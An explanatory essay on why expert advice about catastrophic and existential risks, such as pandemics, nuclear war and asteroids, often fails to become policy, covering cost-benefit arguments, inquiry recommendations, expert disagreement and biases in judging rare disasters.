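# Why expert advice on catastrophic risk often does not become policy

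## The steps between an expert finding and a working measure

Scientists, public inquiries and parliamentary committees advise governments on disasters that few living people have seen, such as a pandemic much deadlier than Covid-19, a nuclear war, a large asteroid impact, abrupt climate change, or an accident or attack involving a new technology. Most of the advice is about what to do beforehand, including stockpiles, safety rules, sky surveys and emergency plans. Governments have turned some of it into law and spending but have not acted on much of it.

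A *catastrophic risk* is the chance of an event that would kill or ruin a large part of a country's or the world's population. An *existential risk* is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent collapse from which humanity could not recover. Official definitions vary. In the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022), Congress limited existential risk to human extinction and used "global catastrophic risk" for events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Sundaram and Mani, writing in 2025 for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), set the threshold for a global catastrophe at the death of 10% of the world's population. Covid-19 falls well below that threshold, as would a disaster that killed half the people of a small country, though that country's government would surely consider it a catastrophe.

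### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), sort protective measures by when they stop a disaster. Prevention, such as deflecting an asteroid, lowers the chance that a catastrophe strikes. Response, such as detecting an epidemic early and containing it, lowers the chance that a catastrophe already under way becomes global. Resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction, for instance by securing food production for years when dust blocks the sun. The boundaries are loose, since much of the response has to be prepared in advance.

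The three researchers put the relation between these layers into a formula. Let *c* be the probability that a risk gets past prevention, *g* the probability that it then gets past response, and *e* the probability that it then gets past resilience. The probability of extinction from that risk is

*p = c × g × e*

If *c* is 10%, *g* is 20% and *e* is 5%, then *p* is 0.1%, and halving any one of them halves *p*. A planner should therefore ask which is cheapest to halve. For a large asteroid, *g* is close to 1 because the damage is global from the first day, so the money should go to prevention and resilience. For most other risks, the cheap improvements in any one layer soon run out, and a large enough budget is best spread over all three. The calculation leaves out the effects of one layer on another. For example, Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors mention that traffic restrictions during a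 pandemic might slow research on a treatment.

### From finding to upkeep

The same researchers note that someone must carry out a policy after it is designed. Suppose epidemiologists find that hospitals would use up their protective masks within three weeks of a severe outbreak. This finding becomes a recommendation when someone names an action and an actor, such as that the health ministry should hold a six-month supply. The recommendation then needs official attention, which means that someone with the power to act reads it and puts it on an agenda. Adoption is the formal decision to take the measure, by law, budget or order. Funding is a separate step because a legislature can impose a duty without paying for it, or pay for one year only. Implementation means carrying out the measure so that it works when needed, with masks that fit, in warehouses that lorries can reach. Upkeep means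 replacing the masks indefinitely as they expire.

A recommendation can stop at any of these points, including the earliest. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors observe that people who expect blame for creating a risk have a motive to conceal it. Outside experts may then have no finding to work from.

Real measures can also skip steps, such as getting the attention of the elected official in whose name they are made. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who worked on artificial intelligence or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, companies and civil society. One said they had persuaded a senior aide to a member of the U.S. Congress to change a small piece of wording in a directive, which sent a significant sum to research on the ethics of such risks. According to the interviewee, the member neither cared about the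 subject nor understood it.

More often the shortage is of attention. The public and officials may notice a risk only after a sudden, visible disaster, known as a focusing event. A government adviser told Nathan and Hyams in late 2019 that the United States had rethought homeland security only after September 11th, and that pandemic preparedness would probably follow the same pattern.

### Four ways in which a recommendation fails

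Some recommendations are never heard. The evidence for this is mostly testimony, because a proposal that nobody considered gets no written reply. Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people, found partly through one another, and do not claim that this group speaks for all policymakers. One interviewee compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have no room for anything but the next task. Another thought that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders, and that "tail end risk mitigation" would fit better with the concepts they already use. Nathan and Hyams conclude that the topic often "falls between the cracks", almost by accident.

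Governments hear other recommendations and reject them. In July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry made ten recommendations on preparedness. The most important, it said, was to create an independent statutory body for preparedness and resilience in civil emergencies across the whole United Kingdom. Markson (2025) reports in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* that ministers, replying in January 2025, agreed "broadly" with the inquiry's proposals but sidestepped that one. They had already received a similar proposal from a House of Lords committee. One of the committee's members told the House that it had recommended an office for preparedness and resilience under a government chief risk officer, with a standing council of experts to challenge ministers (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

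A legislature may also adopt a measure in weakened form. As introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2022, the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* required the President to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk, which was the bill's stated purpose, and to send Congress an assessment of the risks (ProPublica, 2022). The version that became law in December kept the assessment but dropped the committee. Instead, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Administrator of the Federal Emergency Management Agency must coordinate the work with other departments and report every ten years. The remaining requirements are not trivial, since the U.S. Code calls for expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, a list of threats that includes very unlikely ones, and proposals for assessing them better. But the law provides no standing committee to continue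 the work between reports.

In the last kind of failure, a government adopts a measure and then lets it lapse. For example, one health minister might buy a mask stockpile that no later minister renews, and pandemic plans can be neglected in the same way. An epidemiologist with long experience of advising governments told Nathan and Hyams that Public Health England and the U.S. Centers for Disease Control found it very hard to get sustainable funding "year in year out", because officials treat each emergency as an unpredictable event outside the ordinary budget. This is one adviser's account, and it does not establish how often a particular programme has ended for this reason.

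### Why markets and single agencies supply too little

Economists call a good *public* when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded for not paying. Protection against a global catastrophe closely fits this definition. Suppose a programme costs 10 billion dollars and is worth 1 billion to each of thirty countries. The benefits total 30 billion, but any country that pays for it alone loses 9 billion. Each country does best when another pays, and if they all wait, nobody buys the programme. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), then a research centre in Oxford, concluded that individual nations will tend to underinvest in protection against disasters in general.

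Private companies have even less reason to step in, since they cannot charge everyone they protect. Some also create the danger. A laboratory that does hazardous research would bear only a small part of the harm from an accident, and economists have proposed taxes or limits on such research. But the director of a non-governmental organisation told Nathan and Hyams that a country that imposes safeguards alone may drive the business elsewhere.

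The beneficiaries are badly placed to ask for more. They are scattered across the world and many are not yet born, so they cannot vote, lobby or pay. Recchia and Belfield, two Cambridge researchers, describe how a government is tempted to do little and hope that others will do the work, because the benefits are dispersed and the costs are immediate.

All this explains why there is too little protection, but it does not imply that there will be none. National defence is also a public good, and states supply plenty of it because a government can tax the same people it defends. Recchia and Belfield exempt defence ministries from their criticism because these often have procedures for deciding about extreme risks. The argument applies to the share of the benefit that goes to people in other countries or future generations. Even there it has exceptions, such as the International Health Regulations,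 which are hard to explain if states only ever follow their short-term interest. When Nathan and Hyams asked a United Nations official about this, the official attributed the regulations to the ordinary momentum of policy work, in which people carry on with the task in front of them.

Within a government, another difficulty is that no department is responsible for the whole risk. A severe pandemic affects schools, borders, food supply and public finances as well as health. For the American assessment, Congress listed sixteen groups of offices for the two coordinators to consult, including the space agency, the Treasury and the Army Corps of Engineers. Britain assigns each type of emergency to one lead department. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), Hallett wrote that she had found "significant flaws" in this model because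 departments other than the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, had little ability to oversee and coordinate the rest. The government kept the model. In the July 2025 debate on the *Government Resilience Action Plan*, according to Westminster Brief, a critic complained of an uneven response with nobody taking charge.

International agencies are no better placed. A civil servant at one of them told Nathan and Hyams that staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization respond to member states' mandates, the news cycle and rival agencies competing for the same budget. They gain nothing by looking for risks that no member state has asked about.

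### What governments lack

*Governments are failing to understand global catastrophic risks* (2019) is the University of Cambridge's announcement of *Managing Global Catastrophic Risks*, a report by its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. According to the report, politicians lack incentives to think about distant or emerging problems, especially where vested interests and hard trade-offs are involved, and civil servants often lack the means to do so. Depending on the country and the issue, the researchers found that civil servants were slow to take up new issues, managed risk poorly, or lacked technical expertise or imagination.

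They offered 59 options in five groups: better risk management, better decision-making about the future, an understanding of extreme risks as a whole, better use of futures analysis (the systematic study of possible developments), and more scientific capacity inside government. They wrote that some political systems may need structural reform, but that officials need not wait for it. Recchia and Belfield point to existing work in Finland, where a parliamentary Committee for the Future examines the long-term effects of legislation, and in Singapore, where the Centre for Strategic Futures scans for emerging issues.

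The report emphasises understanding partly because it was the first in a series, and later reports were to cover mitigation and preparation. But British experience suggests that understanding alone does little to prepare a government. According to the University of Cambridge, the centre's director, Catherine Rhodes, placed the United Kingdom ahead of its peers in national risk assessment. Five years later the Covid-19 Inquiry called for "fundamental reform" of the country's emergency planning. Nathan and Hyams's interviews also suggest that understanding is not enough. Their respondents knew that existing arrangements were inadequate, and complained about incentives, competition between states and the lack of a shared language. One said that an official who asks a finance ministry for "preparedness" money will be asked exactly what that means, and budget officers have no standard definition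 to use.

In *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Sepasspour, who had worked in the Australian prime minister's department, argues that governments usually make policy for one catastrophic risk at a time and so miss measures that would help against several. Sepasspour says they lack an *all-hazards* policy, an approach that emergency planners already use for ordinary disasters. One part of it would cover all the risks together, such as a common risk assessment or warning system, and another would account for catastrophic risk in fields like infrastructure, health and foreign policy. Much of the advice is for experts and their funders, who Sepasspour thinks should study risks together and work out options that a government could use.

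Practitioners disagree about how far to treat catastrophic risk as one problem. Nathan and Hyams think their interviews support doing so, since people in different fields described the same obstacles. But a leading AI policymaker told them that it is difficult to have a meaningful conversation "in very general terms", and a United Nations health security specialist expected turf battles to defeat any "lovely system" designed from above. The general approach makes most sense for assessment and planning, where the work overlaps, while a laboratory safety rule still requires someone who knows about laboratories.

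### Measuring the gap

One way to measure how often advice leads to action is to count how many recommendations are adopted. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* is a public list, and the UK Government (2025) has published its own account of progress on each one. In June 2025 it declared recommendation 8, which concerns published reports about preparedness, closed. Such counts give every recommendation the same weight, so a government could adopt nine out of ten and omit the one the inquiry considered most important. The government also judges for itself when a recommendation is complete. And the count covers only advice that somebody had to answer. A public inquiry or a parliamentary committee gets a formal reply, but no minister has to respond to 59 options from a university, so the figures largely leave out advice that went unnoticed.

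Another way is to compare a target with the result. This works best where the target is a number or a date, as with surveys that must find a stated share of dangerous asteroids. For the American assessment, the department had to report to Congress by 23 December 2023. Pielke (2024), writing in mid-November 2024 in *Global Existential Risks*, put its publication two weeks earlier, about ten months after the deadline. A third method is to map existing rules against hazards to find gaps, as Kemp and Rhodes do in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*. The map shows where rules are missing, but a treaty that covers a hazard may still not work.

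None of these methods shows whether the advice was right. A government may turn down a measure because it costs too much, duplicates something or would not work, and experts themselves disagree. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors cite two scholars on underground refuges. Jebari recommends building permanently staffed ones, while Beckstead argues that these would add little because isolated peoples, submarine crews and shelters already exist. Any decision about refuges therefore goes against the advice of one of them. The Covid-19 Inquiry's first recommendation is to reduce the number of bodies responsible for preparedness and its tenth is to create one, a tension that a sceptical minister could use.

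Adoption is also weak evidence that advice had an effect. The UK Government (2023) accepted many of the Lords committee's recommendations, but said it had already identified many of the improvements through its own reviews. If that is true, counting adopted recommendations would credit the committee with changes the government would have made anyway.

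## What a recommendation contains besides facts

To tell whether a government had good reason to reject expert advice, one has to separate the factual estimates in the advice from the value judgments. Consider again the recommendation that a health ministry hold a six-month supply of protective masks. Suppose epidemiologists put the chance of a severe outbreak in the next ten years at 10% and expect the masks to prevent 2,000 deaths if it comes, and the supply costs 500 million dollars over the decade. On average, the ministry would save 200 lives, at 2.5 million dollars each. To decide whether to buy the masks, someone must also judge how much preventing a death is worth, when the same money could pay for cancer treatment or a tax cut.

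Epidemiologists know far more than most citizens about outbreaks and masks, and a purchasing officer knows what the masks cost, but none of them has special authority on how much avoiding a death is worth. A citizen can accept all their figures and still want to spend the money on something else.

Facts and values are not always easy to separate, because a definition can contain a value judgement. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, raise the concern that a term such as "existential catastrophe" can be both normative and non-normative. Two people who expect the same events may therefore give different probabilities of such a catastrophe because they disagree about which futures would be ruinous.

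### How small a risk is small enough

Before a new particle collider began operating at Brookhaven in the United States, some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a lump of hypothetical matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists had theoretical arguments against this, which their colleagues generally found convincing. Two groups also calculated upper limits on the risk, one from the Moon's survival under 4.5 billion years of cosmic rays and the other from the rate at which stars explode. The second group put the limit at 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year run and called it "safe and stringent".

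Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that this ceiling, multiplied by the world's population, still allowed for 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious ceiling allowed for 60,000. Both figures were upper limits, and the true risk could have been zero. Kent objected that theoretical physicists and administrators had decided what risk was low enough without involving risk specialists or representatives of the public. He calculated that, to be consistent with existing radiation policy, the risk would have to be no more than about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> per year, even if future generations counted for nothing. After his criticism, the group that had studied the Moon withdrew its reassuring remarks about the ceilings and declined to say what level would be acceptable, though it still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient.

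Kent found an earlier case in a published interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the physics, thought Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head".

### The price of a small chance of death

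Governments routinely make such judgements when they regulate roads and factories. Many use the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), the total that people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one death avoided. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The US Department of Transportation uses a VSL of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Economists estimate the VSL by asking people or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job.

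The value of a statistical life (VSL) is evidence about what people want, but an agency using it must still decide whose deaths to count, how much to discount deaths years in the future, and whether to count a death from cancer as worse than one from a road accident.

An agency may also stop putting a dollar value on lives and health. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did this in January 2026 for the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone under new clean air rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). Under President Biden, Newsday reports, the agency had estimated that its proposed rule on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths by 2032 and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. The EPA now considers such figures misleadingly precise. It will still quantify the reductions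 in emissions while it looks for other techniques, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). Uncertainty is a good reason to publish a range, but reporting costs in dollars and benefits in tonnes makes regulation look less worthwhile.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), apply the standard method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Most of their probabilities come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next century at 5%, and that of an existential catastrophe at 3% from engineered pandemics and 10% from AI. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such event is

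*1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.90) ≈ 17%*

The risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people is about 1.85% per decade. With a world population below 9 billion, at least five people in nine would die. Shulman and Thornley conclude that an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then propose a package of measures, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. The benefit to the United States is

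*benefit = reduction in each person's risk of death × number of people × VSL*

| Input | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of catastrophe over ten years | 0.1 percentage points | The two researchers' judgement |
| Share of people killed | At least 5/9 | Their definition and a population projection |
| Americans | 330 million | Population figures |
| VSL | $7 million | Lowest Department of Transportation figure for 2021 |
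| Discount rate | 7% a year | Highest rate that the White House's regulatory office tells agencies to use |
| Cost of the package | $400 billion | The two researchers' projection |

Cutting the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, so discounting reduces this to $646 billion, which is still more than the package costs. About 79% of the life-years saved belong to Americans who are already alive, and their share alone is worth about $510 billion. Shulman and Thornley conclude that the United States spends too little even if foreigners and future generations count for nothing. Under assumptions they consider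 more reasonable (a fall of 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

Most of the inputs are cautious or easy to check. The exception is the fall in risk of 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley say they lack the space to defend in full. They ask the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. With the cautious inputs, the package breaks even at a fall of about 0.06 points, so its costs would exceed its benefits if the true fall were 0.05 points. To accept the 0.1-point figure, a reader who puts the total risk at 1.85% has to believe only that the package removes about a twentieth of it, while a reader who puts the total risk at 0.1% has to believe that the package removes all of it.

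In a written exchange with Thornley, Ord doubted that the stated estimates would secure the money. An analyst would judge each part of the package separately, and if the package only just passes on average, some parts will probably fail. The result also doesn't carry over to smaller countries. Britain has about a fifth of the population of the United States and, by Ord's estimate, uses a VSL about a fifth as high, so the benefit to Britain alone would be some 25 times smaller. Thornley answered that the assumptions were deliberately conservative, that the calculation left out smaller catastrophes, and that countries could share the cost. Sharing would help, but it requires international cooperation, which is difficult because countries have an incentive to free-ride.

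### Whether citizens' willingness to pay is the limit

Longtermists hold that improving the very distant future is among the most important things people can do now. Shulman and Thornley advise them not to ask governments for more than cost-benefit analysis supports. If the loss of future generations outweighs almost everything else, a government should accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed colonies whose inhabitants train to rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley argue that no democratic government could keep up such a policy, and that imposing one on unwilling citizens would be wrong.

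They expect this restraint to do little harm to the future, because the best measures already pass the ordinary test and each further measure reduces the risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer research that halves the first chance lowers the total by half a percentage point. If a detection system has already halved the second chance, the same research lowers the total by only a quarter of a point.

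Citizens may also care about the future for its own sake, and the two researchers would count this concern. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for refuges that mainly serve the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. Surveys would be needed to find out how much people would really pay.

Ord disagreed that going further would be undemocratic. He argued that voters elect representatives to act on their ideals as well as their interests, and that the most admired leaders have often persuaded an unconvinced public, as when slavery was ended. He agreed that a policy nobody can get through is useless, but this concerns whether the policy is feasible rather than whether it is democratic. He also denied that longtermists must demand vast sacrifices, since a person can give future people equal weight and still limit what the state may force on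 the living.

The two sides agree on some cases. Thornley agreed that a wasteful $10 million safety rule would not be undemocratic, and Ord agreed that halving incomes to lower the risk by one in a million would be objectionable. They still differ over whether people who do not yet exist have a claim that present voters may not overrule. Cost-benefit analysis counts future people mainly to the extent that living people are willing to pay on their behalf, and a citizen can understand the economics and still consider this unjust.

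### Cremer and Kemp's criticism of the experts

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, question the experts who supply the probabilities. They mainly criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk, which combines a strong form of longtermism with total utilitarianism (the view that people should maximise total well-being) and transhumanism (the view that going beyond the present human form is valuable). They note that under the original definition of existential risk, a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would count as a catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war, and they suspect that few people would agree.

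Cremer and Kemp also think the field's methods make personal judgements look objective. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk, assumed a 1% chance that 10<sup>54</sup> people will live in the future. He inferred that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth far more than saving a billion lives. Cremer and Kemp reply that expected values are least reliable when the probabilities are tiny and nobody can check them. They suggest a plausibility threshold, below which a speculative risk would not attract significant resources. They also doubt the survey of machine learning researchers behind Ord's figure for AI, a figure that Shulman and Thornley also use.

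The experts are also unrepresentative. Most of them work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of the field's money comes from a few billionaires. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unrepresentative view may be right, but they think it is risky to rely on one alone.

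Cremer and Kemp are most worried about what a government might do with advice on catastrophic risk. They fear that it could use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers that it then keeps. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11th, and the nuclear threat led it to give the President alone the power to launch a nuclear attack. Bostrom has written that some future technologies might require worldwide surveillance in real time. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to put their policy recommendations to citizens' assemblies, and they want a wider range of people in the field.

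Cremer announced the paper online in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), where EA stands for effective altruism, a movement with close ties to the field. A reader posting as Rubi replied that the paper tried to do too much and often made claims without arguing for them. Rubi said it left out, for example, the reasons for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, and how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. Cremer answered that the paper was meant as a list of open questions, and that little peer-reviewed work supported developing protective technologies first. Another reader said that researchers in the field regularly proposed stopping or regulating AI, and that most recent longtermist work did not depend on the techno-utopian assumptions.

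Cremer also reported that some senior scholars had tried to prevent publication because they feared losing funding. Several funders wrote that they would not hold the paper against its authors, and one commenter said that whoever gave the warning did not speak for Open Philanthropy, a major funder. These replies are reassuring about the funders, but some researchers may have kept quiet anyway.

Much of the criticism does not apply to Shulman and Thornley's calculation, which depends only on the deaths of Americans and what Americans would pay to avoid them. But Cremer and Kemp distrust numbers like the 0.1-point fall in risk. They also warn about state power, and the $400 billion cost does not include any loss of liberty. Democratic control might even lead to more protection. Cremer and Kemp cite evidence that the public is often more cautious than its government, for instance about using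 nuclear weapons. Democratic control would still not resolve Rubi's point about future generations, who cannot sit in an assembly.

### Expert disagreement as a reason to wait

Officials sometimes give disagreement among experts as a reason for doing nothing. Whether it is a good reason depends on how much it changes the estimated reduction in risk. Suppose half of a government's advisers think that Shulman and Thornley's package would lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points, and the other half think it would do nothing. If the government trusts them equally, its estimate is 0.1 points and the package still passes a cost-benefit test. If only a quarter of the advisers expect the reduction, the estimate drops to 0.05 points and the package fails.

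*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) criticises an editorial in *Nature*, and other dismissals of existential risk from AI, for overlooking basic points about managing risk. People insure their houses without expecting a fire, and a government can likewise prepare for a disaster that most of its advisers think unlikely.

Thornley pointed out that an unbiased speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But such estimates may well be biased, because people who choose to study a danger probably take it more seriously than those who do not. An official may therefore want a second opinion from experts with no stake in the matter, as Kent recommended for colliders. Waiting also makes sense when better evidence will arrive before the danger does, or when the recommended measure could cause harm.

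### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of influenza. Laboratories identified a swine virus that scientists thought was related to the 1918 pandemic virus, and blood tests suggested that more than 200 soldiers had caught it. Nobody knew whether it would spread further, and manufacturers needed months to make a vaccine. Federal health officials recommended vaccinating the whole country. President Gerald Ford announced the programme in March, and Congress funded it.

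Vaccination began in October, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine in about ten weeks. The epidemic never came, and in December officials suspended the programme after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and occasionally death. Later studies found roughly one additional case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or around 400 in all.

Here the government adopted the advice, funded it and carried it out quickly, and the result was widely seen as a fiasco. But the outcome alone does not show that the decision was wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that in March there was a 2% chance of a pandemic that would kill 100,000 Americans, and that vaccination would prevent half of those deaths. The programme would save 1,000 lives on average, which is a strong reason to go ahead. Yet an official who always acted on such odds would see no pandemic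 49 times out of 50.

Neustadt and Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the next health secretary, criticised officials for treating whether to make the vaccine and whether to use it as a single decision. Making and storing it cost money, whereas giving it to healthy people also exposed them to side effects. By October, months had passed without the virus reappearing anywhere. Producing the vaccine in the spring is therefore easier to defend than starting mass vaccination in the autumn. Supporters of immediate vaccination made the serious argument that influenza might cross the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people.

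### Telling a failure to act from a justified refusal

A government is justified in refusing a measure if it has considered the measure, can say which part of the recommendation it rejects, and has a figure or value judgement of its own that would change the answer. The masks, for example, cost $2.5 million per life saved. A minister could reasonably refuse them for either of two reasons, both of which outsiders can check. The minister might have credible advice that the chance of a severe outbreak is 1%, not 10%, which would raise the cost to $25 million per life saved. Or the minister might have found a cheaper way to get the same protection, such as a contract with a factory that can increase production quickly.

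If the minister accepts the figures but thinks saving the lives is not worth the money, the disagreement is about values. The minister should say so publicly and apply the same standard elsewhere. A government that spends $14 million to prevent a death on the roads needs a special reason to refuse to spend $2.5 million to prevent one in a hospital. This test does not settle what people alive today owe to future generations. A government that refuses to build refuges because its citizens would not pay for them meets Shulman and Thornley's standard, though many longtermists would still object.

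The most common reason governments give for rejecting a recommendation may be that the forecasts are too uncertain. Uncertainty justifies the refusal only if the measure would not be worth its cost under some estimate that serious experts defend. In that case, the government should say what evidence would change its mind and who is responsible for looking for it. A minister who never considered buying masks has failed to act even if the outbreak never comes.

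## How people judge rare and very large harms

Most people judge dangers by whether an example comes to mind, how strongly the loss affects them, and whether the danger seems likely enough to worry about, rather than by a cost-benefit analysis. These shortcuts work tolerably well for house fires and traffic, where experience corrects mistakes, but less well for a danger that nobody alive has seen and that could kill millions.

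### Recalling an example

*Availability* is the ease with which examples of an event come to mind, and people use it to judge how likely the event is. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a 1979 test of this by the psychologists Combs and Slovic. They tallied how two newspapers reported deaths and compared the coverage with people's errors in judging the probability of various causes of death. The errors correlated closely with the coverage, at 0.85 and 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match. The study cannot show whether the newspapers misled their readers or printed what readers already feared.

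A little experience can mislead people too. Kates studied flood plains in 1962 and found that residents were "very much prisoners of their experience". They didn't worry about losses greater than those from the floods they remembered, and many refused flood insurance even when the government subsidised it heavily.

Solar storms pose the same problem on a larger scale. Noy and Uher (2022) report in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* that the worst storm of recent decades, in 1989, cut off power to more than 6 million people in Quebec for about nine hours. The storms of 1859 and 1921 were roughly three times as powerful, but they mostly disrupted telegraphs because little else ran on electricity. Anyone judging from memory would therefore expect a nine-hour blackout at worst. A study for the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that a repeat of 1859 could leave 20 to 40 million Americans without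 power for five months if there were no spare transformers. Other engineers expect only a brief collapse of the grid, so the 1989 blackout may prove a fair guide, but remembering it doesn't help people judge which forecast is right.

### Feeling the size of a loss

*Scope insensitivity* means that people's concern hardly changes even when the amount at stake changes greatly. In 1997 Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people to evaluate programmes that would save lives, and varied how many lives were at risk. As that number rose, participants became largely insensitive to how many people a programme would save. They called this "psychophysical numbing", by analogy with the way the senses work, where one more candle is obvious in a dark room but barely noticeable in a bright one.

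The economists Rheinberger and Treich review this experiment and many others in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2016). In one from 1984, Slovic and other colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large accidents would have lowered the expected number of deaths by 10%.

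Economists often describe such preferences with a simple function. If *d* is the number of deaths, the badness of an accident is

*f(d) = d<sup>γ</sup>*

When *γ* is 1, each death counts equally, and when it is below 1, each further death counts for less. Rheinberger estimated *γ* at 0.84 from people's choices about road safety. At that value, an accident with 1,000 deaths is about 7 times as bad as one with 100, instead of 10 times. If the same function held for very large losses, the death of 200 million people would be about 110,000 times as bad as the death of 200, although a million times as many people would die. The choices concerned one to six deaths a year, so applying the estimate to losses this large is a long extrapolation.

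Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. People may have no emotional sense of large numbers. They may get less satisfaction from helping when they know how many others they cannot save, or they may respond to an identified victim but not to a statistic.

### Weighing a small probability

*Probability neglect* means reacting to how bad an outcome would be while giving little or no weight to how likely it is. Itaoka and colleagues (2006) found an example in a study of what people would pay to reduce the risk of death from power generation. Participants chose repeatedly between options whose features included the probability of a nuclear accident and the number of people it would kill (4,000 to 20,000). Their choices depended on the number of deaths but not on the probability. Someone who chooses this way would pay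 as much to remove a one-in-a-million chance of an accident as a one-in-a-thousand chance of the same accident.

Gamblers in the laboratory do notice probabilities, but they distort them. Bruhin and colleagues (2010) analysed almost 18,000 decisions about real money and found significant distortions in roughly 80% of 448 people. The usual pattern is to exaggerate small probabilities and shrink large ones. A formula that Prelec proposed in 1998 captures it, with *p* as the stated probability and *w* as the weight it gets in the decision:

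*w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)<sup>α</sup>)*

With *α* at 0.65, for illustration, a 0.1% chance counts as if it were 3%, and a 90% chance as if it were 79%.

Yet people also ignore small chances. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), economists widely accept that people buy less insurance against rare and severe losses than standard theory predicts. Some scholars of insurance think that a risk must pass a threshold before people pay attention to it, and that worriers have a lower threshold. This would explain both patterns, because people would treat a risk below the threshold as zero and give too much weight to one above it. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on such events, describes a similar change over time, in which people neglect a danger before a catastrophe and overestimate similar dangers afterwards. After the Fukushima accident in Japan, for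 example, people living near a nuclear plant in China rated the risk of an accident there much higher than before.

Rounding down does the most damage when a risk recurs. A 1% annual chance of disaster seems negligible in any one year, but over 50 years it adds up to

*1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 40%*

*From a false sense of safety to resilience under uncertainty* questions whether strong aversion to losses is always a bias. Avoiding every small chance of ruin may look irrational in a single laboratory choice but still be right over a lifetime of such choices.

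### The tragedy of the uncommons

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, combines these psychological findings with an argument about incentives. He starts with the tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource gains by taking more and the harm falls on everybody. In the standard example, herders on a common pasture can see the grass getting thinner, and after some bad years they may agree on limits. Wiener argues that societies can overcome such tragedies because they learn from experience to act together.

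Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that people misperceive and mismanage rare catastrophic risks, and he identifies three mechanisms of neglect. The first is the "unavailability heuristic", in which people discount a danger if they can recall no example of it. The second is "mass numbing", in which people's feelings do not keep up with the number of victims. The third, "underdeterrence", can operate even when everyone perceives the risk correctly.

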